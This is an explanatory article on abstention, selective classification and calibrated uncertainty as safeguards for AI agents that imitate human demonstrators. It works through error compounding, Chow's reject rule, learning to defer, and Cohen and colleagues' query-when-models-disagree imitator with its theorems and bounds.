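# Abstention and calibrated uncertainty as a safeguard for agents that imitate humans

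## What is an imitation agent, and why might declining to act keep it safe?

An imitation agent, or imitator, is an AI system that has learned to choose the actions a particular human or group of humans would choose. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of an agent that takes over from a sales representative at a software company and emails potential clients. The agent learns from the representative's own correspondence, so nobody has to specify what makes a good sales email. The aim is for each client relationship to develop much as it would have if the representative had written every message. Abstention is a proposed safeguard in which an agent that is unsure what the human would do asks or stops instead of choosing an action.

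Agents of this kind are already in use. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained one on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages, then let Circle's more than 1,000 employees talk to it, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, reported that Meta was installing software to record its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes as examples for agents that operate computers. Meta suspended the programme after a leak exposed the data inside the company. It has not explained whether it trained any model on the data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

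The human whose actions the agent imitates is called the demonstrator (some papers write "expert" or "mentor"). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, when a client asks about prices, the sales representative might have a 70 percent chance of offering a phone call and a 30 percent chance of sending a price list. The representative probably could not write this policy down. Imitation learning is the attempt to recover a policy from examples of its use.

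Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. The designers record a set of situations and the action the demonstrator took in each. They choose a family of candidate policies, such as a neural network with adjustable weights, and adjust the weights until the network gives high probability to the recorded actions. Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* analyses a version in which each recorded action adds a penalty of log(1/p), where p is the probability the candidate policy gave to that action. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, so a policy is penalised heavily for treating the demonstrator's action as very unlikely. Language models learn to predict text by minimising the same penalty.

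### Why small errors compound

A cloned policy can score well on the demonstrator's emails but do badly when it writes its own. Suppose the agent offers a client a discount that the representative would never have offered, and the client asks for it in a contract. The record doesn't show how the representative would handle this reply, because the representative never provoked one like it. The agent has to guess, and a bad guess takes it even further from the situations in the record.

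*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how fast an imitator's errors can add up. Let ε be the probability that the imitator errs in a situation drawn from those the demonstrator meets, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the imitator's total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. If the agent's actions didn't affect which situations it met, it would make only Tε errors on average.

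A short calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. If an imitator errs with probability ε at each step in the demonstrator's situations, the probability that its first error comes at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If it then errs at every later step, it makes T−t+1 errors over T steps. The expected number of errors is the product of these two quantities, summed over t. For an imitator that errs once in 1,000 times in the demonstrator's situations, the expected numbers of errors are as follows.

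| Steps in the task (T) | Expected errors if errors do not spread (Tε) | Expected errors if the first one leaves the agent lost | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Errors can compound even without the extreme assumption that one slip leaves the agent lost for good. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. Suppose the program errs once in 1,000 predictions when it receives the correct previous item. When it uses its own previous output instead, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected errors in a sequence of 100 items and 284 in a sequence of 1,000.

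It is less clear how often real imitators behave this badly. Foster and colleagues bounded the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the task, whereas the older analysis had worked step by step. They found that the performance gap between the two grows only in proportion to T if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and the imitator uses one set of weights at every step. This result assumes realizability, meaning that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap once they had put the scores on a common scale. But they also proved that when demonstrators vary their actions, as a sales representative surely does, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable.

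Roboticists still treat compounding errors as a problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method introduced by Ross and colleagues, as a standard remedy. The designers let the imitator act, ask the demonstrator for the right action in each situation the imitator reached, add the answers to the training data, retrain and repeat. The excess cost then grows with uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is small and the quadratic growth disappears, but if recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T and the method brings no improvement.

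### Catastrophes and averages

That last case is the one that matters for safety. Here, a catastrophe is harm that no later action can repair. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A sales agent could cause a catastrophe by sending one client's confidential contract to that client's competitor.

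Most guarantees in learning theory bound regret, the total amount by which a learner does worse than some reference policy. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most algorithms with such guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially learn by trying everything. DAgger has a similar weakness because the imitator makes real mistakes while it learns. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no lasting harm. Cohen and colleagues note that, unlike a client relationship, these environments restart.

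Even after training, a low average error is only weak evidence that an imitator will avoid catastrophe. A human representative might send a ruinous email once in a billion times, while an imitator does so once in 10,000 times and is otherwise a perfect copy. Its error rate is 0.01 percent, ten times better than that of the one in the table, yet over 10,000 emails it has a 63 percent chance of ruining the firm. The average doesn't reflect this danger because it gives a ruinous email the same weight as a clumsy greeting. Giving ruin more weight helps only up to a point, because the proofs require a limit on how bad an event can be, and that limit is hard to set for events that humans have almost never let happen. Cohen and colleagues argue that a rise in an event's probability from 1 to 2 percent should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1 percent. People keep devastating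 events rare, so if a human demonstrator almost never lets something happen, that is some evidence that it would be terrible.

### Two ways of being unsure

Whether an imitation agent should abstain depends on what it is unsure about. Cohen and colleagues use a toy example to separate two kinds of uncertainty. A travel agent chooses restaurants for fussy clients and decides each night whether the restaurant should have, among other things, a Michelin star. Some clients want a star every night. Others like variety and want one on two nights out of three, or one night out of three. The travel agent knows each client's taste by intuition and chooses to match, but an imitator has to learn the frequencies by watching.

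If an imitator has learned that a client wants a star on two nights out of three, it still cannot predict what the travel agent would choose tonight. This uncertainty comes from the demonstrator's own variability. Asking the travel agent would not help, because the answer would be a random draw, and the imitator can make a draw with the same odds itself. The imitator would also never finish asking, because no number of answers makes the next one predictable.

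Suppose the imitator thinks it equally likely that a new client wants a restaurant with a star every night or on two nights out of three. If it assumes two out of three and is wrong, it will soon recommend a restaurant without a star, and in the example the client quits at once. Asking helps the imitator learn which is true. One answer without a star rules out "every night", while ten answers in a row with a star lower the probability of "two nights out of three" from 50 percent to about 1.7 percent. An agent has a reason to ask only when its uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance of the demonstrator and more demonstrations would reduce it.

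(There is a complication when the demonstrator can see something the agent cannot, such as a note from a phone call. The demonstrator's choices then look random to the agent, but asking would still help.)

A single probability does not distinguish an agent's ignorance from real variation in the behavior it imitates. An imitator that thinks the client is equally likely to want a star every night or one night out of three will put the chance of a star tonight at two thirds. It would give the same figure if it knew that the client wanted one two nights out of three. To detect its ignorance, the agent needs something more, such as several models of the demonstrator whose disagreement it can measure.

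The same example shows the limits of calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a sales agent is calibrated, nine in ten of the drafts to which it gives a 90 percent chance of matching what the representative would send do match. Suppose that half of a travel agency's clients want a star every night and the other half want one on one night out of three. An imitator that gives every client a two-thirds chance of wanting a star on any given night is perfectly calibrated across all clients, even though its estimate reflects nothing about any individual client. If it acts on that figure, it will disappoint each client in the first group on about one night in three.

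Calibration is also specific to a particular set of cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations, or the human behaviour, in training or calibration and those in use. The world may change. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, imagine a self-driving car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and then meets a blizzard. The demonstrator may change too, as when a firm gives its sales staff a new pricing policy. The agent's own errors also shift the distribution, which is how errors compound. Goel and colleagues note that if the new situations do not overlap with the old ones, even unlimited demonstrations cannot show what the demonstrator would do in the new ones.

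### The argument for abstaining

An agent can abstain in several ways. It can query the demonstrator, who chooses that one action before the agent carries on. It can stop, as when the car in the blizzard pulls over. It can also hand off the rest of the task to the demonstrator, as when the representative takes back all of a client's correspondence.

The case for relying on any of these rests on four premises:

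1. The human rarely causes a catastrophe.
2. The agent can tell when it does not know what the human would do.
3. Abstaining is safe.
4. Abstention is rare enough for the agent to be useful.

At every step, the agent does what the human would do if it knows what that is, and otherwise abstains. As long as it matches the human's behaviour, events unfold as they would have with the human in charge, and the human rarely causes catastrophes. So if a catastrophe happens, either the human would have caused it too, or the agent acted without realising that it didn't know what the human would do, or abstaining caused it. The chance of catastrophe over the agent's working life is at most the sum of the chances of these three events.

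The premise that the human is safe is harder to meet than it sounds, because an imitator copies flaws along with skill. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), demonstrations are often imperfect, so even perfect imitation can turn out badly. Scale also makes rare mistakes more frequent. A representative who sends a ruinous email once in a million times, and writes 10,000 emails a year, will do so once a century on average. A perfect copy that writes ten million a year will average ten ruinous emails a year.

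Recognising its own ignorance is harder for the agent, because it must do so in unfamiliar situations, where it has the least evidence. For ordinary errors, it can ask slightly late. If it asks one step after each error and the representative corrects the situation, the expected number of errors over 1,000 steps falls from 368 back to about one. But to prevent a catastrophe, the agent must ask before it acts, so it has to recognise from the situation alone that it does not know what the human would do.

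Abstaining is safe only if the agent has a safe way to stop, just as a driver in a blizzard needs somewhere to pull over. If the agent asks a human what to do, safety also depends on how quickly someone answers.

Abstention must also be rare, which limits how safe it can make the agent. Goel and colleagues observe that a policy that always stops is trivially safe but useless, while one that never stops is unsafe. Between those extremes, an agent that asks whenever it has the slightest doubt will miss fewer cases where it is ignorant, but will use up more of the time it was supposed to save. An agent that handles 1,000 emails a day and asks for help with one in twenty still leaves 50 a day for the representative, which may be as many as they used to write.

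## When does it pay to decline rather than act?

Abstaining uses up a colleague's time or keeps a client waiting, so an agent should abstain only when acting would do more harm on average. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied this principle to machines that read printed characters, where worn type can make a letter ambiguous. Chow assigned a loss to each possible decision in advance and looked for the policy with the lowest expected loss. Engineers call the result Chow's rule, after this paper and a 1970 sequel.

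In the simplest case, a correct action causes no loss, an error causes a loss of C, and asking causes a loss of c. If the probability of error is p, the average loss from acting is pC, so the agent should act when pC is less than c, which means when p is less than c/C. Suppose the sales representative needs 20 minutes to fix a bad email and one minute to answer a question. The agent should then send any email with less than a 5 percent chance of being bad, and ask about the rest.

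If every difference from the demonstrator's choice counts as an error, an imitator that follows Chow's rule can end up asking forever about choices that are partly random, such as the travel agent's. The designers therefore have to penalize harm, such as losing the client, rather than every mismatch.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the rule for any table of losses in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, where a loss measures how bad an outcome is. For each action, the agent multiplies the loss from each possible mistake by its probability and adds up the results. It takes the action with the lowest total, unless the loss from asking is lower.

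Suppose someone writes from an unfamiliar address, says they are a client's new assistant, and asks for a copy of the client's contract. The agent estimates a 95 percent chance that the representative would attach the contract and a 5 percent chance that they would withhold it. Wrongly attaching it carries a loss of 1,000, because the sender may be a competitor, while wrongly withholding it carries a loss of 2 for the delay.

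| Agent's choice | Cost if the representative would attach (95%) | Cost if the representative would withhold (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach the contract | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Withhold the contract | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Ask, if a question costs 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should ask. If the penalty for asking were 5 instead of 1, it should withhold the contract. Attaching the contract is by far the most likely human action, but it is the worst choice in both cases.

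However, an agent that withholds the contract here is no longer imitating the representative. It withholds the contract every time, while the representative would do so one time in twenty, so the argument that the agent is as safe as the human no longer applies. Someone also had to write the cost table, and one attraction of imitation was that nobody had to spell out what makes a good email. An imitator that uses the table only to decide when to ask keeps more of the original argument, but it still needs at least a rough idea of which mistakes are ruinous.

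The harm from abstaining and the harm from acting wrongly can also be hard to compare, as when one is measured in minutes of a nurse's time and the other in injuries to patients. Designers can then cap the average error among the cases where the agent acts and have it act as often as the cap allows, or they can fix how often it must act and minimise the error. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, in which the agent acts when the expected loss from acting is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and if necessary tosses a weighted coin when the two are equal.

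However, a cap on the average risk lets an agent act in cases whose individual risk exceeds the cap, as long as enough other cases are safe. Suppose the cap is one error in 1,000, and the agent faces 900 emails with no risk and 100 with a risk of 0.9 percent each. The average risk is 0.09 percent, so the agent may act on all 1,000 emails, even though the risk on each of the 100 is nine times the cap. The agent could have avoided those 100 risks by asking.

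### A one-in-a-million threshold

Suppose that asking carries a loss of 1 and a disaster a loss of 1,000,000. By Chow's rule, the agent may act only if the probability of disaster is below one in a million. The threshold is trivial to compute, but it is much harder to find out whether the probability is below it.

The obvious evidence that an action is safe is a clean record. If the true risk per trial is p, the chance of n trials without a disaster is (1−p)^n, which falls to about 5 percent when n is 3/p. So n clean trials rule out any risk above 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug-safety researchers use it to put an upper limit on the risk of side effects that no patient in a trial has had. Ruling out a risk above one in a million at that confidence level takes three million clean trials. An agent that sends 1,000 emails a day would take more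 than eight years to send that many, and a single disaster would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

Even this may be too optimistic, because a count of zero can miss harms that nobody noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they draw conclusions from a count of zero. A leaked contract might go unnoticed for months. An overall count also mixes different kinds of case. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If one email in 1,000 involves a contract, three million clean trials include only 3,000 such emails, which limits the risk for that group to one in 1,000. Chow's rule requires the risk of the email at hand, and a good overall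 record can be very weak evidence of that.

Aviation engineers have faced this problem too. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA study, Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed to fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. To see one failure, testers would have to run a single copy for about 1.1 million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

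Extrapolating from the faults that testers had already fixed also didn't help much. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as testers removed the first six faults. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after testers removed 23 faults, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

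Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But someone also has to judge whether each output is right, as Butler and Finelli pointed out, and this makes an email agent slow to test even though many copies can write drafts at once. At a minute per draft, judging three million drafts would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's working time. For the rarest disasters, then, confidence that the agent is below the threshold has to come partly from assumptions about what it has learned.

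### Acting only where every hypothesis agrees

Computer scientists study the choice between acting and declining under the name selective classification. A selective classifier has two parts, a predictor that proposes an answer and a selector that decides whether to use it. The selector usually gives each case a score and accepts those above a threshold. A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases in which the agent acts. If higher-scoring answers are more often correct, it also lowers the error rate among those cases. Conformal prediction, by contrast, returns a set of candidate answers.

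El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked whether a selector could eliminate error. In their strategy, the learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a definite answer in every situation. It rules out every hypothesis that contradicts a training example, then acts only where all the remaining hypotheses agree.

Suppose the representative offers a discount on orders above some size, and the emails so far fit any cut-off between 40 and 50 seats. Every hypothesis that fits the emails gives a discount on an order for 80 seats and none on an order for 10, so the agent acts in both cases. For an order of 45 seats, the answer depends on the cut-off, so the agent asks. If the representative's true rule is on the agent's list of hypotheses, the examples never rule it out, so whenever all the remaining hypotheses give the same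 answer, that answer is right.

No strategy that guarantees zero error can act more often than this one. If an agent acted on the order for 45 seats, its answer would be wrong under some hypothesis that the data cannot rule out. The guarantee holds whichever situations come up, so a change in the mix of orders cannot introduce errors, although it may make the agent abstain far more often.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also bounded how often the agent abstains. With N hypotheses and m random training examples, the answer rate is at least

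1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1−δ, as long as the agent meets the same mix of situations in use. For 1,000 hypotheses, 100,000 examples and δ of 5 percent, the agent acts in at least 99.3 percent of cases. But the bound gets worse in direct proportion to N, and a list of hypotheses grows quickly. With 20 yes-or-no features of a rule to settle, there are about a million hypotheses, and the agent needs ten million examples to reach an answer rate of 93 percent. A learner that never abstains does much better by its own standard, because the bound on its error grows only with the logarithm of N. Certainty is expensive, and El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that in the worst case no method can make it much cheaper.

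With infinitely many hypotheses, the agent may never act. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed an example in which the situations are points on two facing arcs and each hypothesis is a straight line that separates one kind of point from the other. However many examples the learner sees, the lines consistent with them agree on practically no new point. Real data may be easier, since El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that the answer rate approaches 100 percent if the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. For straight-line rules, the learner can decide whether to abstain without listing the hypotheses. It adds the new point to the training data with one label, then with the other, and abstains if it can find a line to fit each version.

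The more serious problem for imitation is that the theory assumes a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. If the representative sometimes answers a question by offering a phone call and sometimes answers the same question by sending a price list, the examples contradict every hypothesis on the learner's list. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) dropped the assumption of a perfect hypothesis and showed that a learner that may abstain can match the best hypothesis on the list wherever it acts. They also showed that, under certain conditions, the region where it abstains shrinks as data accumulate. But the best hypothesis may still make mistakes, and the exact method requires too much computation, so they approximated it.

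### Learning when to hand over

Engineers who work with neural networks usually train the selector instead of deriving it. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) describes two common designs. One gives the network a separate output for the decision to abstain, and the other adds "abstain" to the list of possible answers. Franc and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict the first model's loss on each case. This works with any predictor, including one the designers cannot retrain.

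All of these methods treat the loss from abstaining as fixed, but if a human takes over, that loss depends on how well the human does. Learning to defer accounts for this. The agent should act if its expected loss is lower than the human's expected loss on the same case plus the loss from using the human's time. Suppose an error is a loss of 100, the human's time is a loss of 1, and the agent has a 3 percent chance of error, so its expected loss is 3. If the human errs on 1 percent of such emails, deferring has an expected loss of 2, so the agent should defer. If the human errs on 4 percent, deferring has an expected loss of 5, so the agent should act.

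The relevant error rate is the human's rate on the cases the agent would refer, which are probably harder than average. Even small rates matter when a disaster carries a loss of 1,000,000. A one-in-a-billion chance of the human causing the disaster would add only 0.001 to the expected loss from asking, but a chance of one in 100,000 would add 10, and the agent could then act at risks of up to 11 in a million. This adjustment does not apply to a pure imitator if an error means departing from what the human would do, because the human then cannot make one. The human's fallibility matters only when the designers judge actions by their results.

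### Calibrated, but wrong about the dangerous cases

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the agent's probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. Calibration is not enough, because an estimate can be right on average but wrong for each group, as with the travel agency's clients. The following invented record of 1,000 emails shows how this can mislead a selector.

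| Kind of email | Number | Agent's stated chance of error | Actual errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 400 | 1% | 0 | 0% |
| Contracts | 100 | 1% | 5 | 5% |
| Price quotes | 500 | 3% | 15 | 3% |

The agent is perfectly calibrated. It stated a 1 percent chance of error for 500 emails and made five errors, and for the other 500 it stated 3 percent and made 15. Yet it ranks contracts, the riskiest group, among the safest emails. If it may act on only half of its emails, it will refer all the price quotes to the representative, handle all the contracts itself, and make five errors. With a better ranking, it would handle the scheduling and 100 of the price quotes and make about three errors, none of them in a contract.

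Further calibration cannot help here. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, proved that an adjustment that keeps cases in the same order does not change which ones the selector accepts at any given answer rate. They measured selectors against an ideal one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. With that selector, a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time could act in 90 percent of cases without error.

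In tests on a standard set of images in 100 categories, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a neural network, made the stated probabilities more accurate but barely moved the selector closer to the ideal. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks brought the largest improvement because it changed the order of the cases. They also suggest checking whether a second model can predict the first model's mistakes better than the first model's own confidence does. If it can, the ranking is missing useful information. In the table above, a second model that only looked for the word "contract" would predict the mistakes better. Their analysis counts all errors as equally bad, so even a selector close to their ideal could let through the few ruinous ones.

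*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) proposes a different goal for the selector, called selective calibration. The selector should reject cases whose stated probabilities are unreliable, so that the probabilities for the remaining cases are calibrated. In the paper's toy example, the predictor's probabilities are correct for inputs with a certain mark and too low for the rest. A selector that accepts only marked inputs eliminates the calibration error, even though many accepted cases are highly uncertain.

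A medical test by Fisch and colleagues shows why training a selector for calibration might matter. The predictor estimated from a lung scan whether a patient would develop cancer within six years. They trained the selector on 6,282 scans from a national screening trial and tested it on 1,337 scans from a Boston hospital, where the patients and scans differed from those in the trial. An ordinary selector, which accepted the most confident predictions, mostly accepted those for low-risk patients and rejected those for a disproportionate number of patients who developed cancer. The selector trained for calibration rejected relatively fewer predictions for patients who developed cancer. Across this task and two image tasks, it cut calibration error by roughly 18 to 25 percent compared with standard selectors.

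That makes the probabilities in Chow's rule more trustworthy only on average. In the email table, the 500 emails with a stated risk of 1 percent are already selectively calibrated as a group, even with the contracts included. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences between subgroups.

Heng and Soh treat selection as a statistical test of whether the predictor is right or wrong about a case. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933, gives the best such test. The selector scores each case by a likelihood ratio, which is how common such cases are among the predictor's correct answers divided by how common they are among its errors, and accepts the case if the ratio is above a threshold. Of all selectors that reject the same share of correct answers, this one accepts the fewest errors.

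When all errors are equally harmful, this is Chow's rule in another form. Multiplying the ratio by the predictor's overall odds of being right gives its odds of being right in a particular case. If an agent is right 98 percent of the time, its overall odds are 49 to 1. For a kind of email that is ten times as common among its errors as among its successes, the odds fall to 4.9 to 1, which means a 17 percent chance of error. The predictor's own top probability would rank cases just as well if it were calibrated for every input. That condition is much stronger than calibration on average, and the agent in the table doesn't meet it.

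The new perspective did lead to better estimates. Heng and Soh compared how far each new input was from examples the predictor had got right and from those it had got wrong, then combined the result with an existing confidence score. They tested this on photographs and on altered versions such as sketches and corrupted images, using a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is no better than chance. With a widely used type of image model, the average was 0.387 for the predictor's top probability, 0.200 for the best existing confidence score and 0.163 for their best combination. The improvement on product reviews was slight, from 0.401 to 0.387 when the reviews differed from those in training.

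To estimate the ratio, the designers need examples of the predictor's errors. Ordinary mistakes are common, but a human's record contains almost no catastrophes, and nobody wants an agent to cause them to get examples. The method can still flag a ruinous email if it resembles emails that went wrong in minor ways, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma does not guarantee this.

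## Can an agent that asks whenever its models of the human disagree keep disasters rare?

El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner, which acts only where all its remaining hypotheses agree, fails when the demonstrator's actions vary. Cohen and colleagues handled this with hypotheses that give each action a probability instead of naming one right answer. Their imitator asks more often when those probabilities differ more. They proved that such an imitator can start knowing nothing about the demonstrator, work in a world that never restarts, and still keep very unlikely events unlikely. The proof assumes almost nothing about the world, but its bounds are weak.

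### How the imitator chooses

The designers start with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy whose probabilities may depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The list may be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered. Each model has a positive prior weight, which expresses how plausible it is before any data arrive, and the weights add up to one. At each step the imitator does the following:

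1. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability the model gave to every action the demonstrator has chosen so far, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These are the posterior weights. The imitator's own actions don't count, because they are not evidence about the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones. A model is in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designers choose α, a small number.
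3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any top model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator, who chooses the action.

Suppose four models have posterior weights of 90, 9, 0.95 and 0.05 percent. If α is 0.01, the agent keeps the first two. If α is 0.001, it keeps the third as well. A smaller α therefore makes the agent more cautious, because it checks more models for disagreement.

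Now suppose the imitator has two top models of how the sales representative answers a certain question. The last two rows of the table add the imitator's own choices to those the representative makes when asked.

| | Offer a call | Send a price list | Offer a discount | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| What the imitator does | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
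| Resulting actions if A is true | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0 | |
| Resulting actions if B is true | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 | |

Model A assigns zero probability to offering a discount, so the imitator never offers one on its own. The client gets a discount only if the representative chooses to offer it.

The rule also stops the imitator from asking forever about choices that are partly random. While it is unsure whether a client of the travel agency wants a Michelin star every night or on two nights out of three, it asks a third of the time. Once only "two nights out of three" is left, the lowest probabilities for the two choices are two thirds and one third. These add up to one, so it stops asking.

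Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain a similar rule with a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. The most pessimistic member's estimate of an action's danger is always at least as high as the correct member's, whereas a majority vote could go against the correct member. Cohen and colleagues apply the same caution to what a human might do, so they take the lowest probability instead of the highest.

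### Why the theorems hold

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, the one that matches the demonstrator exactly. With probability at least 1 − α/w, this model stays in the top set for as long as the agent runs. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, this lower bound is 99 percent.

The true model drops out only if its posterior weight falls below α. The demonstrator's answers can be misleading for a while, but on average the reciprocal of the true model's weight does not rise. The same is true of the wealth of a gambler who plays only fair games and cannot go into debt. If the gambler starts with one pound, the chance of ever holding 100 pounds is at most one in 100. The reciprocal starts at 1/w and would have to grow by a factor of w/α for the true model to drop out, so the chance that this ever happens is at most α/w.

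A second theorem limits how often the agent asks. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, and |A| the number of possible actions. If one cubes θ at every step and adds up the results over an infinite lifetime, the expected total is at most

s = |A| (24/w + 12) / α³.

So θ has to shrink, although the agent may never stop asking. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, its cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would keep asking occasionally after that.

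The cube arises because the imitator gets evidence only when it asks. Cohen and colleagues first studied a learner that sees every outcome, and showed that the squares of the leftover probability have a finite expected sum, because each disagreement between top models is a chance to learn which one is wrong. The imitator asks with probability θ, and multiplying the square by θ gives the cube.

The third theorem concerns disasters. Suppose the true model is in the top set and assigns probability p to an action. The imitator takes that action on its own with probability at most p, since it uses the lowest probability any top model assigns. It asks the demonstrator with probability θ, and the demonstrator then chooses the action with probability p. The action's total probability is therefore at most (1+θ)p. In the table above, the price list reaches this limit, with probability 0.13 instead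 of 0.1.

Over a whole task these factors multiply. Any course of events is at most (1+θ₁)(1+θ₂)… times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances of asking at the first and second steps. An event that the demonstrator would never cause therefore remains impossible. For events that are only unlikely, the product could be large, because the limit on asking is an average and the agent might ask far more than usual during a rare and disastrous course of events.

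Cohen and colleagues allowed for this. Let P be the probability that a bad event happens within t steps when the demonstrator acts throughout, and Q the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model is in the top set. Their proof shows that

P ≥ Q × exp(−(t²s/Q)^(1/3)).

Q therefore approaches zero as P does. The published theorem gives this relationship as an explicit upper limit on Q.

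### What the bound is worth in practice

With two actions, 1,000 steps, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵, and the cube root of t²s is about 17 million. The theorem limits Q to less than 100 percent only if P is below exp(−17 million), which is a decimal point followed by more than seven million zeros. For it to guarantee that Q is below one in a million, P would have to be below exp(−1.7 billion).

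A much cruder argument gives a tighter bound here. Since θ is at most one, each factor is at most two, so their product over 1,000 steps is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. This bound is informative for any event with a probability below 10⁻³⁰¹. No real estimate of human behaviour is that precise, but the requirement is far weaker than the theorem's. With these values, the theorem gives the tighter bound only in tasks longer than about 10¹⁶ steps.

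The limit on asking is just as loose. It allows up to about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps on which the agent is at least 50% likely to ask. At 1,000 emails a day, that many steps would take more than 100 billion years.

These worst-case results hold for every environment and every demonstrator on the list. Cohen and colleagues note that earlier proofs about imitation covered only environments that restart. The theorem shows that a safe imitator of this kind can exist. It gives no information about a demonstrator who causes a disaster once in a billion times, but that is no reason to think the imitator would cause disasters more often.

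Cohen presented the work in a 2021 post on the community blog LessWrong, and the post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, started a long debate. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked whether the imitator's chance of catastrophe could be kept only slightly above the demonstrator's. Cohen thought it could but had not proved it, and was 75 percent confident that the weakness was in the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

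A stronger assumption about the human gives a much tighter bound on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a single action causes the catastrophe, and that in every situation the agent could reach, the representative would take such an action with a probability of at most one in a billion. As long as the true model is in the top set, the agent's probability of taking such an action is then at most two in a billion at each step, and so at most two in a million over 1,000 steps. The theorem's bound is much weaker because it also covers disasters that build up over many steps, and situations that the representative would handle badly but would almost never get into.

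Even under the stronger assumption, the true model has up to a 1 percent chance of dropping out of the top set, after which the agent has no guarantee. That 1 percent is 5,000 times the risk just calculated. The designers can reduce this chance by lowering α, but the theoretical limit on how much the agent asks then rises steeply. The table keeps w at 0.01 and the number of actions at two.

| α | Chance that the true model ever drops out (at most) | Limit on the sum of cubed probabilities of asking |
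|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10% | 4.8 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001% | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |

### The travel agency in simulation

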